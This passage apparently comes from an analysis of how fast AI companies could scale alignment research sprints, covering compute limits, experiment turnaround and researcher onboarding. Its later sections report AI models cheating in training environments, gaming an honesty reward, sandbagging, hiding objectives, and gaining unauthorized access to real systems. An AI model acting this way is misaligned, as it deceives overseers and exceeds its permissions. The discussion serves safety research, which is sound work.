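The last column bears on whether AI systems could improve themselves at an explosive pace without more chips. With ten times the labor, every value from 0.7 upwards gives a pace between 2.4 and 4.6. The extra staff achieve nothing only if experiments and people work in fixed proportions.

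How likely that case is depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they often can. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. Skeptics reply that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and that some methods would have shown no benefit in the small models of 2019.

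Forethought also doubts that estimates from other industries, such as the manufacturing figure of 0.7, apply to AI research. Those estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed only about twofold, and they cover increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. Bottlenecks also tend to be weaker in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of labor and capital. Forethought expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganize research within days or weeks. People need longer, so a planner with mostly human staff should lean towards the lower, short-run figures.

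Later work has not settled the question. Tadepalli includes a substitution elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes it from an existing model. Tadepalli's calculation also covers only the computing power used to run automated researchers, leaving out what experiments need. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* compares the CES formula with another kind of growth model, but its most important unknown is also something nobody can measure yet.

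These calculations leave out the computing power that a sprint frees for research when the company stops scaling. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of one part research to three parts training, stopping all training would quadruple the computing power for research. If the company also stopped making its largest models larger, it could run four times as many near-frontier experiments. Computing power for alignment could grow much more than fourfold if alignment had only a small part of the research budget before. Even if people and experiments turned out to be perfect complements, the extra staff would then have the computing power to run more experiments.

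### Applying these estimates to alignment

All of these figures come from research on making AI more capable or efficient, and they may not apply to alignment. Capabilities researchers can often measure the effect of a change within hours or days, for example by how much computing power a model needs to reach a given result. Alignment has no agreed unit of progress, so it is hard to interpret a claim that 500 people would work "twice as fast" as 50 if neither team can tell how close it is to a trustworthy model.

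This also makes parallel work harder to combine in alignment than in capabilities research. If twenty teams each find a way to make training a little cheaper, a company can test each method and combine those that work. If the teams instead each repair a different fault in a model's behavior, they may still miss the fault that matters, and one repair may undo another. Forethought argues that there are many routes to better AI and that only one needs to succeed. That argument is therefore weaker for alignment, where a company can try several approaches but still needs to know which of them worked.

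Some differences could make extra people more useful. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the exponent falls as a company grows, and an alignment team of 50 is much smaller than even SlowCorp. The team has probably left many obvious experiments undone, so the first newcomers may duplicate little work. Some alignment work, such as evaluating an existing model, also requires no large training run, so computing power would limit it less. Conceptual work needs little computing power too, but by Soares's argument it is the hardest kind to divide among researchers.

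The errors do not all point in the same direction, so no simple correction works from one field to the other. A planner could use a higher exponent for evaluations and red-teaming than for developing a new training method, and check early in the sprint whether larger teams are faster.

### From 50 researchers to 500

Suppose a company expands its alignment staff from 50 to 500 for a 26-week sprint. Assume for now that the 450 newcomers are fully productive from the first day and that computing power grows in proportion to the staff. The serial share, the exponents and the ceiling in the table are also assumptions. The ceiling means the company can organize useful work for at most 200 people, so a staff of 500 counts as only four times the original team.

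| Rule and assumed values | Pace with 500 people | Work done in 26 weeks, in weeks of the original team | Pace with 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, s = 0.3 | 2.7 | 70 | 3.3 |
| Power law, λ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 65 | 6.3 |
| Power law, λ = 0.7 | 5.0 | 130 | 25 |
| Ceiling of 200 people, λ = 0.7 | 2.6 | 69 | 2.6 |

Three of the four rows give nearly the same answer for 500 people, but only by coincidence of the assumed values. A company that observed a pace of about 2.6 after expanding therefore could not tell which rule applies. The difference would matter if it considered expanding again, because another tenfold increase would more than double the pace at λ = 0.4 but achieve nothing under the ceiling. If better tools raised the ceiling from 200 people to 300, the pace would rise from 2.6 to 3.5 without adding anyone, which is worth another 22 weeks of the original team's work.

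Adding staff without adding computing power produces smaller gains. Under Forethought's assumptions (λ = 0.6, with labor and computing power contributing equally), ten times the staff and ten times the computing power make research 4 times as fast, so the sprint produces a little over 100 weeks of the original team's work. If only the staff grows, the pace doubles and the sprint produces 52 weeks of that work.

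Weeks of work in this sense are different from weeks of calendar time. At λ = 0.7, the power law implies that 500 people could finish a 26-week project in 5.2 weeks. But in the plan above, retraining the large model alone takes six weeks, so the project must take longer than 5.2 weeks. The power law may reasonably estimate how many ideas a larger staff tests, but it should not be used to set the end date of a project with long fixed steps.

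Amdahl's law is more useful for predicting the end date, because a planner can estimate the serial share from the critical path, which takes 22 weeks. If the six weeks of retraining are the only part that extra people cannot shorten, the serial share is 6/22, or 0.27, and ten times the staff would finish in 7.6 weeks. If the five weeks for developing the change to training cannot shrink either, the share rises to 0.5 and the project takes 12.1 weeks. Ten times the staff could write code and analyze results faster during those five weeks, but if the team spends most of that time waiting for small models to train, the later date is more realistic.

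## Shortening the experiment cycle

A company can spend fewer weeks waiting for small models to train by reducing turnaround or by planning experiments so that fewer of them depend on earlier results. Turnaround is the time from deciding on an experiment to having a result that can guide the next one. In a 26-week sprint, cutting turnaround from ten days to five increases the number of rounds of experiments a team can complete from 18 to 36.

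### The steps of one experiment

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers, which a program scores. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reason about a request's purpose and an answer's possible consequences, to test whether this makes it refuse harmful requests more reliably. They did all the training on one workstation with four graphics processors (GPUs), using versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and timed most of the steps.

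Choosing the question needs no machines, but a bad choice can waste a whole experiment cycle. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One described a subtle kind of bug, in which researchers realize only from the results that their question was misguided, and expected a significant gain from avoiding it. A day spent checking the question is short compared with a two-week training run, but when training takes an hour, running the experiment is often quicker than thinking the question through.

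Next, researchers write the code. The interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so AI agents that write code would speed these up most. Large experiments lose less time to bugs because researchers find most of the bugs in small runs first.

Many experiments also need new data, and producing it took Zhao and colleagues longer than anything else. The model wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations and a second model checked them, which took three to five days for each model size. When they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the data instead, it took one to two days, limited mainly by how many requests the provider would accept.

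Once an experiment is ready to run, it may have to wait for free machines. One of Forethought's interviewees described a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. The wait depends heavily on how busy the machines are. In the simplest textbook model, one machine processes jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. The average wait is nine times the average job length if the machine is busy 90% of the time, but only equal to the average job length if it is busy 50% of the time. A company that keeps all its machines busy to avoid waste therefore makes its researchers wait. During a sprint, it may do better to leave some machines idle for experiments on the critical path.

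Training time depends on the training stage and the size of the model. The table adds two sources to the workstation's figures. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used a one-billion-parameter model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, for *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Training | Parameters | Machines | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
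| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 to 8 billion | 4 GPUs | 40 minutes to 1 hour 49 minutes | Zhao and colleagues |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 billion | A100 and H100 GPUs | a few hours | *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32 billion | 256 GPUs per run | 36 hours | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 billion | 4 GPUs | 10 to 13 hours | Zhao and colleagues |
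| Reinforcement learning | 4 billion | 4 GPUs | 17 to 19 hours | Zhao and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 billion | A100 and H100 GPUs | several days | *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | large cluster | about 5 days | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Added stage before fine-tuning | 1.7 to 8 billion | 4 GPUs | 4 to 14 hours | Zhao and colleagues |
| Pretraining | 1 billion | A100 and H100 GPUs | several days | *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* |
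| Pretraining, with two short follow-up stages | 32 billion | 512, later 1,024 GPUs | about 47 days | Ettinger and colleagues |

The largest of these models took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, although Ettinger and colleagues had already worked out the recipe on smaller models. Unstable machines accounted for some of that time. They stretched one set of runs from 18 hours to several days and used up at least one of the five days spent on reinforcement learning. Engineers who keep the machines running can therefore shorten turnaround even if they know nothing about alignment.

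Evaluation took Zhao and colleagues one to two hours per model. Their GPUs needed only 10 to 30 seconds to answer each set of up to 300 test questions. The safety tests then had to wait for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers over the internet, so more GPUs would hardly have helped. After evaluation, people still have to interpret the results and decide what to do next.

For the model with 4 billion parameters, generating data takes about four days, the added stage nine hours, reinforcement learning 18 hours and evaluation an hour and a half. The total is a little over five days, not counting the time people need. If training took no time, the total would fall by only about a fifth. Having Claude write the data would save about two and a half days, nearly half the total. A planner should therefore time every step before ordering more GPUs.

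### What more computing power can shorten

With more GPUs, researchers can clear the job queue, generate data faster and run many experiments at once. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model with four learning rates, which determine how much each update changes the model. They ran all four in parallel in 36 hours, which would have taken six days one after another on 256 GPUs.

*Five Fatal Assumptions* (Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah, 2026) argues that every phase of AI development has a minimum duration that extra engineers cannot reduce. It lists tuning such settings among the phases that must follow training in sequence. The four simultaneous runs are a counterexample to that sequence, but the general point holds, because each run needed at least 36 hours on the machines it had.

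Shortening a single run is harder. Each training step uses a batch of examples to update the model's parameters, and the next step starts from the updated model, so the steps must run in sequence. Within a step, GPUs can divide the batch. A larger batch keeps more GPUs busy and reduces the number of steps the model needs. Trammell bases his ceiling on parallel research partly on sequences of this kind. His claim that more computing power adds experiments without shortening each one is true only of runs whose batches are already large.

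All the examples in a batch help to estimate the same adjustment, and once that estimate is accurate, further examples hardly improve it. The critical batch size is roughly the point at which larger batches stop paying off. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, use a formula for it that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018. Let B be the batch size, C the critical batch size, and K the smallest number of steps in which any batch size could reach a given level of performance. The number of steps is then

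K × (1 + C/B)

Each step uses B examples, so the run needs K × (B + C) examples in total. Both totals are easiest to read as multiples of their minimums, which are K steps and K × C examples.

| Batch size as a multiple of the critical size | Steps as a multiple of the minimum | Examples as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

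Suppose a company adds GPUs in proportion to the batch size, so that each step takes the same time. Increasing the batch from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size makes the run 2.5 times as fast and uses 1.6 times the computation. The next fourfold increase makes it only 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times the computation. After that, even unlimited GPUs could shorten the run by at most another fifth.

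Below the limit, the gains can be large. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 image recognition experiment that cut training from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256, with the same accuracy. The formula is less reliable for small batches. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that the formula makes a batch size of one the best choice, which contradicts experience with the usual training methods.

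Longer runs can use larger batches, but batch size grows more slowly than run length. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) relies on an earlier estimate that the critical batch size grows as the amount of training text raised to the power of 0.47. With 100 times the text, a run can use batches about 9 times as large, but it needs about 11 times as many steps.

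Better methods can sometimes eliminate training steps when adding GPUs cannot. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off as training progressed. They therefore began a run with small batches and doubled the batch size twice during training. Their one-billion-parameter model needed 43% fewer steps than the original and ended up slightly better.

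Li and colleagues looked for the same limit in reinforcement learning on math problems. The model learned about as much per answer with batches of 512 to 8,192 answers, but not with 16,384. On the same GPUs, larger batches cut the time to a given score by up to 29%, because GPUs generate answers more efficiently when they work on many at once. This speedup required adjusting the learning rate. When the team doubled the batch without adjusting it, the model needed 67% more answers and training became slower overall.

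Communication between GPUs sets another limit. A company can divide each training step among more GPUs, but they must exchange results before the next step, and they must compute the model's layers in order. Ettinger and colleagues trained their largest model on 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of 8 million, or about 690,000 steps. At the speed they report, 1,024 GPUs need about four seconds per step. If, for illustration, communication made every step take at least one second, the run would last at least eight days on any number of GPUs.

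Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* how large a three-month training run could be on 2024 hardware. Above about 10^28 arithmetic operations, a hundred times the largest run at the time, GPUs would spend much more of their time waiting for data. Above about 10^31, communication delays would make the run impossible. These limits are theoretical, and newer hardware may shift them. They are lower for a sprint, because three months would take up half of a 26-week plan, and a run that must finish in two weeks has to be much smaller.

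Training runs on long agent tasks are the hardest to shorten. An agent has to take its actions in order, since each depends on the outcome of the last. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model must also finish a batch of attempts before each update. If each attempt takes two hours and training requires 160,000 attempts, batches of 1,024 mean about 156 updates and 13 days, even with unlimited GPUs. Batches of 8,192 would reduce this to about 20 updates and 40 hours, provided that batches of this size work as well for agents as they did for math problems. Developers can also update the model before the slowest attempts have finished, but it then learns partly from attempts made by older versions of itself.

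### Replacing the full run with something cheaper

Because the longest runs are so hard to accelerate, researchers try out most ideas on smaller models. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Forethought's interviewees disagreed widely about how much more time a company could save by doing experiments at smaller scales whenever possible. One expected experiments to go 5% faster, and another expected them to go ten times as fast.

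A good idea can look useless when tested on a small model. Ettinger and colleagues report that models trained with little computing power often do no better than chance on math, coding and multiple-choice questions. They therefore measured the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, which can reveal progress before the model gets any answers right. But one of Forethought's interviewees suggested that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all.

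Other results look better in a small model than in a large one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the added stage cut the success rate of malicious requests by 72% in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 81% in the largest, so the safety benefit carried over. But the stage raised the average score on general tasks by 29 points in the smallest model and only 7 in the largest, so researchers who tested only the smallest would have greatly overestimated that gain.

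Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size followed a similar course during training in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also tested a way to estimate it with less compute, from how much the gradients vary between examples. This estimate rose and leveled off much like the measured value in the smaller model, but not in the larger one. In both models it was too low by several orders of magnitude.

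In alignment research, a small model may not have the fault that researchers want to fix. If a model is not capable enough to plan a deception, researchers cannot use it to test whether a fix would stop a more capable model from doing so. Small models are more reliable for testing fixes to faults they already show.

Researchers can also start from a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, and skip the part of the run that they do not want to change. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a run that started from a public checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The original training had taken 1,907,359 updates to reach that checkpoint, and the new run needed only 23,852 more. The checkpoint included the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to set how far each parameter moves. A run resumes less smoothly if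 only the model was saved.

A result from a checkpoint may apply only to that point in training. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size using short runs from many checkpoints, and found that large batches did no harm from later checkpoints but would have harmed the model near the start. Someone who tested only a late checkpoint would wrongly conclude that large batches are fine throughout. A checkpoint also contains any faults the model has already learned, so experiments that start from it cannot test whether different pretraining would have prevented them.

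Stopping weak runs early saves computing power, but not always time. Suppose 16 versions of a fix would each train for eight days. If researchers stop the weakest eight after one day, four more after two days and another two after four days, they use 40 days of machine time instead of 128. But the last two runs still need eight days, so the final answer comes no sooner. The sprint gets shorter only if other experiments are waiting for the machines, or if an early failure is clear enough to help researchers decide what to try next.

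The setting that performs best early on may also be the wrong one for a full run. Schaipp analyzed 246 training runs and found that the best batch size grew with the amount of training text to the power of about 0.57. The best batch size for a run of 1% of the full length is therefore about 14 times too small for the full run. Schaipp's short runs were trained to completion, but stopping long runs early carries the same danger. Reinforcement learning can also keep improving a model for weeks. Ettinger and colleagues continued their best run for another 21 days after the first release and got a better model.

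Researchers can try to correct for length by fitting a trend to several short runs. Schaipp tested this with few runs by keeping only two batch sizes for each combination of model size and text. A trend through the better run in each pair gave an exponent of 0.21 instead of 0.57. A formula that used both runs in each pair gave about 0.56 from the same 68 runs. Runs with poor settings are therefore worth keeping in the analysis, even if nobody wants to continue them.

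Changes late in training are the quickest to test, because fine-tuning takes hours where pretraining takes weeks, but later training may undo them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with a smaller and smaller share of safety examples. Ordinary models became less safe as the share fell, while models that had gone through the added earlier stage of training changed little. The pattern was similar when reinforcement learning rewarded only general performance. A fix that works when fine-tuning includes many safety examples may therefore fail if the company later trains the model on something else, so researchers have to include that later training in the test. For the model with 4 billion parameters, another round of fine-tuning and evaluation takes three to four hours. Researchers also cannot learn from a late test what the same change would achieve earlier in training, where it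 lasted better in this experiment.

### Searching 1,024 settings

A company can run more experiments per round and need fewer rounds, instead of making each round shorter. A search over one ordered setting shows how much time this saves. Suppose researchers can apply a fix at 1,024 strengths. They know that the strongest removes the fault, and that if one strength works, every stronger one does too. But stronger versions also make the model refuse more harmless requests, so they want the weakest one that works. Soundaramourty and colleagues claim that finding this kind of balance takes weeks of tuning, but they give no measurements. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, including seven days per round.

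With one run per round, the researchers test the middle of the range and discard the half that cannot contain the answer. After ten rounds, one strength remains. With three runs per round, they can split the range into four parts and keep one. They then need only five rounds, because 4^5 = 1,024. In general, k runs split the range into k + 1 parts, and r rounds are enough if (k + 1)^r is at least 1,024.

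| Runs per round | Rounds | Days | Total runs | Extra runs for each further day saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 10 | |
| 3 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 0.14 |
| 31 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 2.2 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 7 | 1,023 | 137 |

Saving the first 35 days takes five extra runs, and saving the last seven takes 961. Each saving requires more extra runs than the one before because halving the number of rounds means squaring the number of parts in each round, which adds far more runs when it turns 32 parts into 1,024 than when it turns two into four. In the fastest search, almost all the runs test strengths that an earlier result would have ruled out in a slower search.

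The fastest search also needs enough machines for 1,023 runs at once. A company that can run only 31 at a time would need 33 rounds, or 231 days, to test every strength. The two-round search takes 14 days on the same machines. Cutting turnaround from seven days to three and a half would halve the duration of every search in the table without adding runs.

Extra runs can be more valuable for avoiding mistakes. If each run has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, a search with one run per round gets all ten answers right about 60% of the time. One early mistake sends every later round to the wrong part of the range. If the researchers run each test three times in parallel and take the majority answer, the chance of getting all ten right rises to about 93%. This requires 30 runs instead of 10, but the search still takes 70 days.

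Open-ended questions gain less from parallel runs. In the threshold search, researchers know every possible answer in advance, and each run has only two outcomes. To do ten steps in one round, they must cover every possible outcome at each step, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 runs. If each result could lead to three different next experiments, ten steps would take 29,524 runs, and with ten, they would take more than a billion.

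Even these numbers hold only if researchers can list the next experiments before they see a result. When a fix fails for an unexpected reason, the next idea usually comes from studying the failure.

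## Redirecting researchers and bringing them up to speed

Studying an unexpected failure requires people who know both the model and the methods of alignment research, but most people a company moves into a sprint know only one of the two. The estimates for a staff that grows from 50 to 500 assumed that all 450 newcomers were fully productive from the first day. In practice, newcomers to a project or model need a ramp-up period before they are fully productive, and during it they take up some of the experts' time.

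### Brooks's law

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's mainframe operating system OS/360, which came out late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted this was an outrageous oversimplification, but programmers still call it Brooks's law.

Brooks gave several causes. Newcomers must learn the technology, the project's goals and the plan of work. Only the people already doing the work can teach them, so the project loses some of its best labor when it is already late. The team also has to divide the work again, which wastes part of what it has done, and a larger team spends more time communicating. Some tasks cannot be divided at all, and Brooks compared these to pregnancy, which takes nine months regardless of the number of women.

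In one of his examples, three people should finish a job of twelve person-months in four months. The part they planned to finish in one month takes two, so nine person-months remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves seven person-months for five people in the last month, so they miss the deadline.

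Without the newcomers, the original three would have finished at the end of the fifth month. With them, even after the time spent on training, the team would finish about two weeks earlier if nothing else went wrong. Brooks concludes that the product is just as late as if nobody had joined, because the team must also divide the work again and test the product for longer. For his conclusion to hold, this extra work has to take about three person-months. A company that can give newcomers separate pieces of work, such as a new set of evaluations, avoids much of it.

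### When adding people has helped

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick tested Brooks's law with a computer simulation of software projects that included hiring, training and communication. In *Software Project Dynamics* (1991), they found that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. Adding them early was much safer than adding them near the end. Brooks discussed their work in the 1995 edition of his book and kept his law as a rule of thumb, meant to stop managers from adding people without thinking.

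Steve McConnell, who writes about software management, argued in *Brooks' Law Repealed* (1999) that Brooks's law applies mainly to the last phase of a project. Many projects that look nearly finished are only in the middle because the original estimate was too low, so new people still have time to become useful.

Studies of open-source software disagree on whether output per developer rises or falls as teams grow. *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that doubling the number of active developers typically multiplied output by about 2.5. This corresponds to a parallelization exponent of about 1.3, so each developer would produce more in a larger team. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) found that output per developer fell as teams grew, across 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers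 in total. It probably fell more where developers increasingly had to edit each other's code. Neither study directly tests Brooks's law, because volunteers choose when to join and a project that is going well attracts more of them.

It helps that a sprint's newcomers arrive at the start, but the sprint may end before they are fully productive. In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Zhou and Mockus measured how many tasks developers completed per month after joining a project. The number leveled off within a few months in small and medium projects, but took up to twelve months to do so in large ones. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, they found that developers were still improving after three years. If newcomers to alignment needed twelve months to become fully productive, a six-month sprint would end halfway through that period.

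### What a redirected researcher already knows

People who move within a company have already learned some of this. Someone who has spent a year training the company's models can start a run, find the right data and recognize a broken machine, and knows roughly how the current model behaves. An outside hire with years of alignment experience may need weeks to learn the same things.

Some alignment work mostly requires this kind of knowledge. One example is repairing environments, the tasks a model attempts in reinforcement learning, so that the model cannot get a high score by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month in April. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the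 environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned them to training only after fixing them.

An experiment suggests that this was alignment work and not just maintenance. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model was willing to take harmful actions to get a high score, including attacking simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. Capabilities researchers who build environments can therefore reduce a source of misalignment without first learning a new field.

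Redirected researchers often lack threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could cause harm. Anthropic found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes its answer. Alignment researchers try hard to avoid this because it might teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. To a newcomer who doesn't know of that danger and only wants better answers, the chain of thought can look like a harmless extra training signal, so they would not report the setting as an error.

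Newcomers also have to learn alignment methods such as building misaligned test models or interpreting a network's internal activity. They may pick up the tools within weeks, because much of the code resembles what they used before. Learning how results can mislead them probably takes longer. In February, Anthropic rewarded a model for honesty, and the model learned to raise its score by adding excessive disclaimers, without becoming more honest in the way the researchers wanted. The company went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environments. A rising score is usually a good sign in capabilities research, so people from that field have to get used to checking what else could have raised it.

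Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some of the warnings from Anthropic's automatic monitors as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic doesn't report how experienced these reviewers were, but similar mistakes are likely in a sprint that assigns hundreds of newcomers to such reviews. An expert could recheck a sample of the warnings they dismiss.

A newcomer could easily read too much into one result in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI gave two models very difficult hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, and the newer Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that these figures describe behavior in tests, not in normal use. An experienced alignment researcher would also want to know whether Astra had recognized that it was being tested.

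### Auditing an unfamiliar model

The opposite problem arises when an alignment researcher knows the methods but not the model, perhaps because the company has just hired them or finished training a new model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them the goal or how the model had been trained.

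The hidden goal was to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits.

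Each team had three days. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the goal. The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the model into unusual behavior and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

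Experts can therefore learn something important about an unfamiliar model within days if they have full access to it. The experiment cannot show which kind of access mattered most, because there were only four teams and the same three received both the parameters and the training data. The task was also easier than a real audit, because the teams knew they were looking for something and the training data contained documents that described the errors. Such documents would not exist for a goal that developed by accident.

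Later audits were less successful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell these from the ordinary ones. Its most dependable method was further training on correct answers, which brought out hidden abilities but sometimes made an ordinary model look suspicious.

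Other researchers had AI agents do the auditing. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent investigate the model from the four-team experiment, which had a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in about 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help an agent that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. Human newcomers may have the same difficulty, and a course on the tools would not be enough to prevent it.

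Real incidents can take longer to understand than any of these experiments allowed. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. A month later, its researchers were still investigating, even with full access to the models. They had preliminary explanations but had not fully established whether the models knew they were acting on the real internet.

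Security measures can make the access problem worse. Since April, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model parameters. This makes theft harder, but it can also leave a newly transferred researcher without the right permissions, in the same position as the team that failed. A planner should count the wait for access as part of ramp-up.

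### What people achieve in short fellowships

Research fellowships are the closest thing to a trial of how quickly newcomers can contribute to alignment. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, pairs participants with experienced mentors for about three months, and many continue longer. Research managers help participants plan their work, so mentors don't have to do all the teaching.

One project from its winter 2023–24 program became *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper showed that in each of 13 open models, a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Anthropic runs a fellowship that lasts several months, and reported that more than 80% of its early fellows produced a paper.

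These results show that some newcomers can finish useful research within the length of a sprint, but they are a poor guide to how well the average redirected employee would do. Applicants to these programs have chosen the subject themselves and often prepared for it, and only a small share are accepted. Participants also get a mentor who has already picked a suitable question. A company that moves 450 people at once cannot be as selective, and the supply of mentors would limit it long before the supply of machines did.

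### Twenty experts and forty newcomers

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Forty newcomers join twenty experts. The newcomers produce nothing useful at first and improve steadily until, after eight weeks, each produces as much as an expert. Until then, each newcomer takes up a quarter of an expert's time. The example leaves out duplicated work. Output is measured in expert-weeks, the amount one undisturbed expert produces in a week.

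On the first day, teaching takes the time of ten experts and the newcomers produce nothing, so the team works at half its old pace. Newcomers add the equivalent of five experts with each week that passes. After t weeks, for t up to 8, the team has produced

10t + 2.5t²

expert-weeks, and the experts alone would have produced 20t. The pace is back to normal after two weeks, but by then the team is ten expert-weeks behind. It catches up at the end of week 4, when both totals are 80. By week 6 it has produced 150 expert-weeks instead of 120, or 1.25 times as much.

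From week 8 the team works at three times its original pace. By week 26 it has produced 1,320 expert-weeks of work, 2.5 times the 520 that the experts would have produced alone, although the team is three times as large. It has lost 240 expert-weeks, 160 to the newcomers' learning and 80 to teaching them.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even | Output by week 12, relative to the experts alone | Output by week 26, relative to the experts alone |
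|---|---|---|---|
| None | week 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Ramp-up takes 16 weeks | week 8 | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| Each newcomer takes half an expert's time | week 8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Newcomers level off at half an expert's output | week 8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| All three changes | week 24 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

In a six-month sprint, the quality newcomers eventually reach matters more than how much teaching they need, because the teaching is temporary but any shortfall in their output lasts for the rest of the sprint. In a three-month sprint, a company that is wrong about all three assumptions would produce less than half of what it could have produced by letting its experts keep doing their own work.

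If the team breaks even before the ramp-up ends, the break-even time is twice the ramp-up length, times the share of an expert's time each newcomer takes, divided by the newcomer's final output. With the original assumptions, this is 2 × 8 × 0.25 / 1 = 4 weeks. The number of newcomers doesn't affect the break-even time, because each takes the same amount of expert time and later adds the same output.

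The shape of the learning curve affects when the team breaks even. If newcomers produce nothing for four weeks and then improve steadily until week 8, the team breaks even in week 8 instead of week 4. This may be more realistic where people have to wait for access or finish a course before they can begin.

The number of experts limits how many newcomers can start at once. If each newcomer takes up a quarter of an expert's time, 450 newcomers would need 112 teachers, but the company in the earlier example has only 50 alignment researchers. If it starts with 150 newcomers, and after eight weeks they help teach the other 300, everyone is fully productive from week 16. With a parallelization exponent of 0.7, the sprint then produces about 88 weeks of the original team's work, compared with 130 if everyone had been productive from the first day. Even the lower figure assumes that people with eight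 weeks' experience can teach as well as the experts.

Total output can also rise while work on the critical path is delayed. In the 26-week plan, researchers first build misaligned test models and then develop a change to training. If the people building the test models spend half their time teaching for eight weeks, those models take eight weeks instead of four. The project then ends in week 26 instead of week 22, even though the company is producing more overall. The interpretability work has ten spare weeks in that plan, so its experts should do more of the teaching.

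### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 two leading companies interrupted parts of their training and moved staff to safety and security. Much of the work went into securing computers and monitoring models, so none of these episodes was an alignment research sprint of the kind Greenblatt and Larsen describe. But they show what companies have finished in a few weeks or months.

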